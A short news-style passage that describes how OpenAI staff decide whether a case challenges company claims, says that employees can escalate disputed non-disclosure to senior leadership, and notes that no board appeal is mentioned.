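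For now, OpenAI's own staff decide whether a case challenges one of the company's claims. Employees who think their colleagues have wrongly kept a case private can take it to senior leadership. Fried and Sabin don't mention any appeal to the board.
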